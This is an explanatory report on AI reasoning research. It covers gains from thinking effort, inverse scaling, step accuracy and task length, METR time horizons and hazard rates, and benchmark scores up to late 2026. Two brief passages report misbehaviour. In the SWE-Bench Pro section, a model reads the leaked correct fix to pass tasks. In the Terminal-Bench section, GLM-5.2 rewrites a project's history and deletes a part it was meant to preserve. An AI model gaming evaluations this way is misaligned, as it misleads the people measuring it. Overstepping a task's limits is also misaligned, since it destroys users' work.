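Epoch estimated that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about nine times its pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Epoch also used the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and a mock AIME, and compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across these comparisons, its central estimate was that reasoning was equivalent to about 10 times more pre-training compute, with values between 1 and 100. The reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, far less than pre-training would typically have needed for the same improvement.

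Unlike the V4 comparison, this figure includes the benefit of reasoning training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, which let Epoch estimate the effects of reasoning training and of thinking before answering separately. The two contributed roughly equally. Because the gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2 times from each.

The estimate is very uncertain. Neither company had confirmed the pairs. Epoch inferred the Claude pair from Anthropic's description of 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch thought o3, which it had also paired with GPT-4o, was very possibly based on GPT-4.1 instead. It had few models to fit the curves to, and some may have been trained on the test questions. It also ignored other improvements in training methods over the period, which could have made the estimate too low.

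Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, and larger token budgets tended to give larger gains. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, the gain on the mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning gave essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch had suitable pairs to compare.

A tenfold gain applies to the first generation of reasoning models, from o1-preview to o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but is a poor guide to 2026 models. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning. A current model with thinking turned off has still had that training, so it can't replace GPT-4o as the baseline in the calculation.

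### Where more thinking stops helping

The results from Sun and colleagues cover the range between no thinking and a lot of it. These are the scores, in per cent, for GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Test | Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| AIME 2026 | Luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
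| GPQA Diamond | Sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Luna | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |

On the AIME, 93% of Sol's total gain came from raising the thinking setting from none to low, partly because its score was nearly at the maximum after that. V4-Pro shows the same effect. Moving from High to Max added 1.2 points on HMMT, where the model already scored 94%, but 10.9 points on Apex. The same extra thinking may therefore still help on harder problems. Luna's Terminal-Bench score was still rising at the highest setting tested.

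*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 open models and also found that accuracy levelled off at much lower compute on GSM8K and the MATH problems than on the 2025 AIME and GPQA. Its curves combine results from different kinds of models, so they are weaker evidence about how much one model gains by thinking longer.

In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled how long two older open models with 32 billion parameters thought before answering. If a model was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait", and when it reached the limit they made it answer. One of the models, a version of DeepSeek R1, scored 37.8% on 60 AIME problems with 2,000 tokens of thinking, 46.5% with 4,000, 53.8% with 8,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. Each doubling added less than the one before, and the last added 1.1 points.

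They also report that accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and then fell, which they attribute to "overthinking". This claim is much less convincing, because the fall is only 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they counted 61 answers that changed from right to wrong and 43 that changed from wrong to right. That would mean accuracy fell, but their own scores rise slightly over that range. Their curve is reasonable evidence of diminishing returns, but not that more thinking lowers accuracy.

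Some gains at higher effort don't come from better reasoning. SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can fix faults in real software, but its original test environment can include later versions of the software that contain the correct fix. Sun and colleagues found that Sol read this fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high, while its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. After they removed the later history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings, and Luna's gain from low to extra high effort shrank from 45.5 points to 9.1. They used only 44 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but all eight models scored lower at their top setting after these changes.

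Much larger token budgets can still help when a model can keep working on a problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. The UK's AI Security Institute, where most of the researchers work, also supplied results from two cybersecurity tests. Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench and the cybersecurity tests kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so tests with small budgets may miss some of the progress between generations.

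These token counts include all input to the model, and each call allowed at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning. In the main experiment, models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in half of the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was right. The results therefore mostly measure the value of more attempts, tool use and feedback, and don't show that one uninterrupted chain of thought keeps improving over millions of tokens.

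### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Thinking for longer clearly makes some models worse at some tasks. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to construct such tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1.

In the simplest task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without extended thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With irrelevant computer code in the question, it fell to about 80%. In the longer chains of thought, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distracting material.

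o3 mostly resisted these distractions but had trouble with trivial questions worded like famous puzzles. One such question gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. o3 did better when Gema and colleagues added irrelevant material, probably because this made the puzzle harder to recognise.

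Another task was to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study had the strongest relationship with grades, but as Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

The strength of the evidence depends on how the experiment varied the length of thinking. In one set-up, the researchers asked for more or less thinking, so a fall in accuracy can reasonably count as an effect of the request. In the other, they had the model answer each question five times and compared its shorter and longer answers. In this comparison, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% on the fruit question with five distractions, but it showed no such fall when they controlled the amount of thinking. A model that makes an early mistake may think for longer because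 it is trying to recover, in which case the mistake causes the extra length. The same doubt applies to the logic-grid puzzles, where longer answers were consistently less accurate in the second set-up but the results were mixed in the first.

Because the researchers designed these tasks to produce the effect, the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use. On GSM8K and other standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high with longer thinking.

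It is unclear whether 2026 models still have this weakness. Sun and colleagues used ordinary benchmarks without trick questions of this kind, and the models they tested on the AIME and GPQA generally did best at or near the highest effort setting. Declines at higher effort were more common on tasks with tools. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 fell from 80.9% at high effort to 73.0% at maximum, a difference of seven tasks out of 89. But each model ran each task only once per setting, and when Sun and colleagues checked another coding benchmark with four runs, models lost previously solved tasks about as often as chance would predict. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on tasks with tools and where higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

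A more consistent pattern is that models can score lower with a little thinking than with none. Claude Sonnet 5 scored lower at low effort than with thinking off on the AIME (72.3% against 79.7%), GPQA Diamond (78.8% against 81.8%) and Terminal-Bench (57.3% against 75.3%). Perhaps at low effort the model also shows less working in its visible answers, and so writes fewer useful steps in total.

Extra work can also cause damage when a model is acting on files. In one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to clean up a software project. At maximum effort, it checked more but also rewrote the project's history and deleted a part it was supposed to preserve. Its run at lower effort passed.

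One way to avoid such losses is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if a reliable check finds that the answer is wrong. On Terminal-Bench, Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time with this method, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest effort. A second attempt at any effort would probably produce some of that improvement, and the method works only when the answer can be checked.

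## How accuracy per step limits the length of a task

When one uncorrected mistake ruins a task, a short formula relates a model's accuracy per step to the length of task it can finish. Real models don't meet the formula's assumptions, but it is a useful baseline for working out where and why they differ from it.

### The basic relation

Suppose a model carries out each step correctly with probability $p$, each step is independent of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting $p^n$ equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model completes at that rate:

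$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For a step accuracy of 99% and a success rate of 50%, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Success on 100 steps | Success on 500 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 8% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 693 | 223 |

When the accuracy per step, $p$, is close to 1, $\ln p$ is almost exactly $-(1-p)$, so the length at 50% success is about $0.693/(1-p)$. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. At low accuracy, improvements add far fewer steps. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% per step only extends the length from 1 step to about 1.4.

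A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step gets, on average, one more question right on a test of 200 one-step questions. That gain is too small to distinguish from noise, but the model can now finish tasks twice as long at the same success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. If the task length a model can complete half the time doubles at a steady pace from 1 step to 128, its accuracy per step rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 98.9% and 99.5%, which looks like a plateau on a chart of short-test scores.

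The same formula can support a pessimistic conclusion, as in a 2023 talk where Yann LeCun made similar assumptions on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Whether the formula supports optimism or pessimism depends on how fast the error rate falls and whether the assumptions hold.

### A task that needs only execution

A model can also fail a long task because it chose a bad plan or lacked a fact. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that removes both causes. The model gets a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after those two words is 57. The list of words is the plan and the dictionary contains all the facts the model needs, so any failure comes from carrying out the steps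 incorrectly.

Seven open models each did the task 100 times, answering directly without thinking first. They were Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy were the same at every step, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower to fail that often. Its accuracy on the first word was higher than that, so it probably fell on later words.

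Larger models lasted for many more turns. This is surprising because extra parameters usually help by storing more knowledge, which this task doesn't need. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a trend.

Sinha and colleagues then split up the task to see what caused the errors. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, even over long sequences. Their accuracy slowly declined when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and it was clearly worse when they also had to look the numbers up. Models seem to struggle most with keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

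### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, contrary to the formula's assumption that $p$ is constant. The growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused the drop. To separate these two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

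With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone lowers their accuracy. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3 and a large Qwen3) stayed almost perfectly accurate. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell in every model, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pre-training, since a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another.

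Self-conditioning starts only after the first mistake, so it can't explain why a model's flawless runs are short. It matters more for tasks where a model can still recover from a mistake. The formula is too pessimistic about these tasks because it ignores recovery, but self-conditioning makes recovery less likely.

With thinking on, the Qwen3 models no longer showed the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of plausible continuations. They may also have done better because the software deleted their thinking from earlier turns and their new thinking didn't refer to earlier answers. Models without thinking also improved when they saw only the most recent turns. That remedy suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but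 the latest step in a software project rarely does.

Other remedies helped less. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps still got worse as the history contained more errors. Asking Gemma3 to recheck the total at every turn helped early on, but the extra text soon filled its context window. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

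Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic tests of agents (models that act through tools or in simulated settings). They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). This is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because nobody reran these tasks with the earlier mistakes removed. An agent that keeps repeating a useless search may do so because it has found no better option, not because its earlier mistakes influenced it.

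### How many steps fit in one answer

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and found the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Even DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words when they had to answer immediately. DeepSeek R1, which thinks first, managed over 100. The last column below gives the step accuracy each length would require, according to the formula.

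| Model (with thinking) | Steps at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list was 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. The lengths are approximate because cost limited the tests of these models to between 20 and 50 runs. All four models date from 2025 and now have successors, so the table is better evidence of how step accuracy affects task length than of what current models can do.

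Addition is also a somewhat easy test, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter and a transformer could in theory learn to add many of them in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel. Without written steps, no model could multiply even two matrices. As with addition, thinking allowed models to handle substantially longer chains.

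### A half-life for AI agents

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a skilled person needs instead. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, provided it has not failed already. If $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, its success rate on a task of length $t$ is

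$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps, and $h$ works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for a higher success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord compared these predictions with estimates from METR, which fits a curve of success rate against the time tasks take humans. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.322 given the noise.

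The constant-hazard model fit people less well. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half and above 20% at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, apparently an arithmetic slip that understates the gap.) This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. But METR's human curve also pools people of different ability, and Ord pointed out that a pooled curve falls more slowly than any one person's would.

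### Why Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit

In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about 9% as long, as The Decoder reported. If the risk of failure per minute of task length were constant, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

Part of the mismatch may be noise. METR's tests then included only 14 tasks of eight hours or longer, and the next version had 31 (METR, 2026). In a January note on the limits of these measurements (METR, 2026), a researcher said he had no idea whether the true 50% horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The lower bound of the confidence interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Yet if the 80% figure is right, even the lower bound of that interval gives a ratio of 0.25, so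 noise in the 50% horizon alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

Another explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when $\kappa = 1$, which gives Ord's curve, and falls over time when $\kappa$ is below 1. Hamilton found that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for people. He took this to suggest that people who get through the first few minutes of a task rarely fail later, while models make random errors throughout.

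This persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard, and in February 2026 he concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the hazard "systematically" declines. The change matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while a declining hazard with $\kappa = 0.6$ gives about 15 seconds.

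But the Weibull fit doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5 either. A ratio of 0.09 requires $\kappa$ to be about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models, which Ord found puzzling. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer than the Weibull's. Existing data are therefore little help in estimating the length of task a model can do with 99% reliability.

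### Different tasks, different hazards

A falling curve of this shape can arise without any error correction. Suppose 60% of tasks are relatively easy for a model, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and that the hazard is constant within each task. The average success rate is then 80% at about 28 minutes and 50% at about 4 hours 46 minutes, which almost exactly matches METR's figures for Opus 4.5. The hazard appears to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy group.

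Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026) proved a general version in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80% horizon of a METR-type curve is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards produces exactly the same curve. Even a perfect measurement of such a curve therefore couldn't show that the hazard declines within a task. This undercuts the inference that Hamilton and Ord drew from $\kappa$, though it doesn't show that their conclusion is false.

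There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when the same model attempted the same task repeatedly, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If success depended only on the task's length and the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Failures are therefore less random than the step formula suggests, and depend largely on whether the model can do the particular task.

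Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for models. When the success rate barely changes with task length, a small change in that rate can change the 80% horizon a lot. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes falls in that range, which is another reason not to read much into the exact ratio.

Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve. If some tasks labeled as one hour really take ten minutes and others take six hours, the success rate at "one hour" combines results from easy and hard tasks. METR had no usable measured time for 29% of its tasks, so it used experts' estimates. Estimates are much more common for the longest tasks, which are the most expensive to time.

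Researchers disagree about how to allow for all this. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, modelled the difficulty of each task separately and argued that METR's 80% horizons were too long by roughly a factor of ten. In the discussion below the post, a researcher on METR's side replied that its curve already averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length, and Moss withdrew part of his explanation. For the model thought to be Opus 4.5, the researcher gave METR's newer 80% estimate as 42 minutes, while Moss's figure was about 5 minutes. A statistician working with METR had built another statistical model, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He thought Moss's figures were low partly because they included tasks whose human times were only estimates.

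Repeated runs can test whether the hazard is constant. If it is, a model is as likely to succeed four times in a row on one task as to succeed once on a task four times as long, whatever the task's half-life. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should therefore be a quarter of the usual 50% horizon. According to figures that Zhao cites from Merlet Echavarría, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4, on average across models. If the hazard fell during each task, the factor would be more than 4.

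Zhao's own analysis, which compared single successes with pairs, supports the same conclusion. It found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, even runs from separate batches suggested that the hazard rises within a task. Early errors may lead to more errors, or tasks may get harder for models faster than they get longer for people.

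These findings are tentative. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that only a task's difficulty makes repeated runs of it agree. In METR's newer data, the evidence for a rising hazard disappeared among the leading models when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The analysis is also a single-author preprint in which AI assistants did much of the mathematics and drafting, although Zhao says he checked the proofs and results. Running agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task would be a much better test.

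It is also possible that counting chances to fail is the wrong way to think about long tasks. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* compares a task's length to the strength of a chess opponent. In a Bradley–Terry model, each side's chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A model of strength $h$ therefore has a chance $h/(h+t)$ of completing a task of length $t$. This makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, which is close to the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without assuming that the task consists of steps.

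### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The step formula is also relevant to an argument that began in June 2025, when Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed once a puzzle passed a certain size. One puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, requires moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

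The collapse came with two other odd results. Models used fewer tokens on puzzles beyond their limit, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts. On the simplest puzzles, ordinary language models often did better than reasoning models.

Small slips can explain part of a model's collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, even if its ability to reason about the puzzle stays the same. With $N$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^N - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and squares the success rate. A model that makes 99.5% of moves correctly would solve 5 disks (31 moves) 86% of the time, 7 disks (127 moves) 53% of the time, and 10 disks (1,023 moves) less than 1% of the time.

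Output limits can also make a model fail a long task. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens a move, writing them out would take more than 300,000 tokens, too many for a single answer from a typical model of the time, so a score of zero on this puzzle shows little about the model's reasoning.

Apple's best evidence against the argument from length is River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues say that models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves. Step accuracy would have to be below 94% for small slips to cause failure half the time in 11 moves. That is unlikely, given the long correct sequences the same models produced in the Tower of Hanoi. The difficulty in River Crossing is probably finding moves that satisfy all the rules.

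However, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs when the boat holds three. Apple's researchers had tested six or more pairs and marked the models wrong. The objection is correct, so those scores are meaningless. But as Shojaee and colleagues replied, it doesn't affect the failures at three pairs.

If a model has a 99.99% chance of writing each token correctly, it has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. The same comment disputes any claim that long outputs must therefore fail, on the grounds that this calculation leaves out a model's ability to recognise its limits and adapt. This objection is fair for slips in a chain of thought, but a wrong move in the final list still counts as a failure.

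Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi, and later for Checker Jumping, which takes fewer moves. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They saw this as a sign of a more fundamental weakness in carrying out logical steps. Sinha and colleagues largely agree about the weakness but object to calling it a failure to reason. The models followed a correct plan for many moves before making a mistake, so giving them the plan should hardly help. On this reading, the two papers' results are compatible, at least for the Tower of Hanoi, and much of their disagreement is about whether "reasoning" includes carrying out a plan without errors.

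### A million steps without an error

Later in 2025, researchers solved a far larger Tower of Hanoi by changing the system around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a correct solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without error correction, a model would have to average no more than about one mistake per 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of completing the puzzle correctly.

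The system split the puzzle into single moves and generated at least three answers for each. It discarded answers with warning signs and chose among the rest by vote. Most moves needed only a few samples, and after the first three rounds the number of undecided moves shrank exponentially until none remained. A simpler rule of accepting the first answer to get three votes would also have produced a perfect solution.

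Voting works well here because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose each of a model's votes has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and all the wrong votes on a given move agree. Under the simpler rule, the wrong move wins only if it gets three votes before the right one does, which happens about once in 100 million moves. The chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is then about 99%, compared with effectively zero without voting.

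Sinha and colleagues found that voting at each turn barely helped on their running-total task. They tested it on Gemma3 12B without thinking, mainly in a version with two words per turn. The model nearly always got that version wrong, so voting couldn't help. Splitting up the task probably helps too, because a model that sees only the current position has no long history of its own mistakes to copy.

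The million-step result shows that $p^n$ isn't a fixed limit on systems built from language models, but the method suits this puzzle unusually well. A known rule determines every move, and software can easily check whether two answers match. In a software project, the right way to divide the work may be unclear until much of it is done, and two good solutions to the same part may look different. Even in the Tower of Hanoi, a few moves took many more rounds of voting than the rest. If the model's most common answer to one of those moves had been wrong, extra votes would have made the task more likely to fail.

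## Scores on hard tests, release by release

Between 2024 and late 2026, leading models went from failing most questions on several hard tests to answering nearly all of them correctly. Scores rose first on school mathematics and doctoral-level science, then on research mathematics and visual puzzles, and most recently on games that come without instructions. Progress has been slower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. Some gains are hard to measure exactly because evaluators corrected the tests or changed the harness.

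### What the tests ask

AIME problems have whole-number answers and usually take several steps. In one of the easier problems from 2024, someone walks 9 km and stops at a coffee shop for a fixed length of time. Including the stop, the outing takes 4 hours at one speed and 2 hours 24 minutes at a speed 2 km/h faster. The task is to find how many minutes it takes at 0.5 km/h above the slower speed. A solver has to find the slower speed (2.5 km/h) and the length of the stop (24 minutes), which gives 204 minutes.

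The creators of GPQA Diamond ask people not to post its questions online, so that they stay out of training data.

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, with problems about as difficult as research mathematics. One public problem, from an easier tier, is to find a degree-19 polynomial that meets several geometric conditions and compute its value at 19. The answer is a 25-digit number, which a program can check instantly and nobody could guess.

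Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 questions written by specialists in many fields. One of the public questions is how many pairs of tendons one small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Someone who knows the anatomy can answer at once, but careful reasoning is of limited use to anyone else.

The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI tests are meant to be easy for people but hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-2, the model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between 2 and 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. People can therefore solve the puzzles without training, but a typical person might not solve them all.

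ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so it can finish a game and still lose points for wasted moves.

### The record

Developers reported most of the scores below for their own models. Claude Opus 5's scores, except on the ARC tests, come from a comparison table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Anthropic's score for Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam comes secondhand from TecAdmin. ARC Prize measures the ARC-AGI scores itself. A blank cell means neither the launch results nor ARC Prize's tables have a comparable score. All figures are percentages, and the AIME column gives the exam year in brackets.

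| Date | Model | AIME | GPQA Diamond | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Who reported the non-ARC scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3 (2024) | 50.6 | | | | | OpenAI |
| Sep 2024 | o1 | 74.4 (2024) | 77.3 | | | | | OpenAI |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | 88.9 (2025) | 83.3 | | 24.9 | 3.0 | | OpenAI |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 94.6 (2025) | 85.7 | | 35.2 | 9.9 | | OpenAI |
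| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 100 (2025) | 92.4 | 14.6 (old set) | 45.5 | 52.9 | | OpenAI |
| Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 91.3 | | 53 | 69.2 | 0.5 | Anthropic |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.7 (2026) | 94.6 | 83.0 | | 92.5 | 7.8 | OpenAI; Sun and colleagues for AIME |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | | 93.7 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 90.4 | 30.2 | OpenAI's comparison table |
| Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 96.0 | 97.6 | 57.2 | 95.0 | 62.7 or 99.9 | OpenAI |
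| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | | | | 74.2 | 93.8 | 97.7* | Anthropic |
| 10 Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | | | | | 94.2 | 99.1* | |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | | | | | 95.8 | 100* | |

GPT-6 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores because ARC Prize ran it on two harnesses. Asterisks mark scores that probably come from the more favourable kind of harness. ARC Prize lists one set of scores for the GPT-6.2 models together, and the table gives those scores for Astra.

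### The first jump

On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved fewer than one problem in ten on a single attempt, and o1 solved almost three in four. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o missed about 98 of the 198 questions, and o1 missed about 45. These scores alone don't show why o1 did better, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero made a similar gain on the 2024 AIME using only reinforcement learning.

Scores on both tests then came too close to the maximum to show much further improvement. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* gives OpenAI's scores on the 2025 AIME as 94.0% for GPT-5.1 and 100% for GPT-5.2. By then, the problems and solutions had been online for about ten months, so some may have been in the training data.

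In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, which means it gets about 8 questions wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, scores 95.3%, and Claude Opus 5 scores 93.7%. Astra and Opus 5 differ by four or five questions, too few to say much about which model is better at science.

### From 5% to 97.6% in research mathematics

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. GPT-5.2 reached 14.6% that December. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch's own tests, which used the same harness and maximum effort for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10%, GPT-5.5 about 75%, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, 88%. In September, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

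Meanwhile, in June 2026, Epoch published a second version of the problem set, which addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. These corrections could have raised scores without any improvement in the models, but they can't explain much of this rise. Even if wrong reference answers had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a model scoring 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the rest, far below 97.6%.

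OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, which could have helped OpenAI's models. Fable 5's score suggests, though, that a model can do very well without that advantage. The test also has too few problems to rank the leading models precisely. Astra's lead of 9.8 points over Claude Fable 5.1 is about four problems.

### ARC-AGI-2 and a sudden leap

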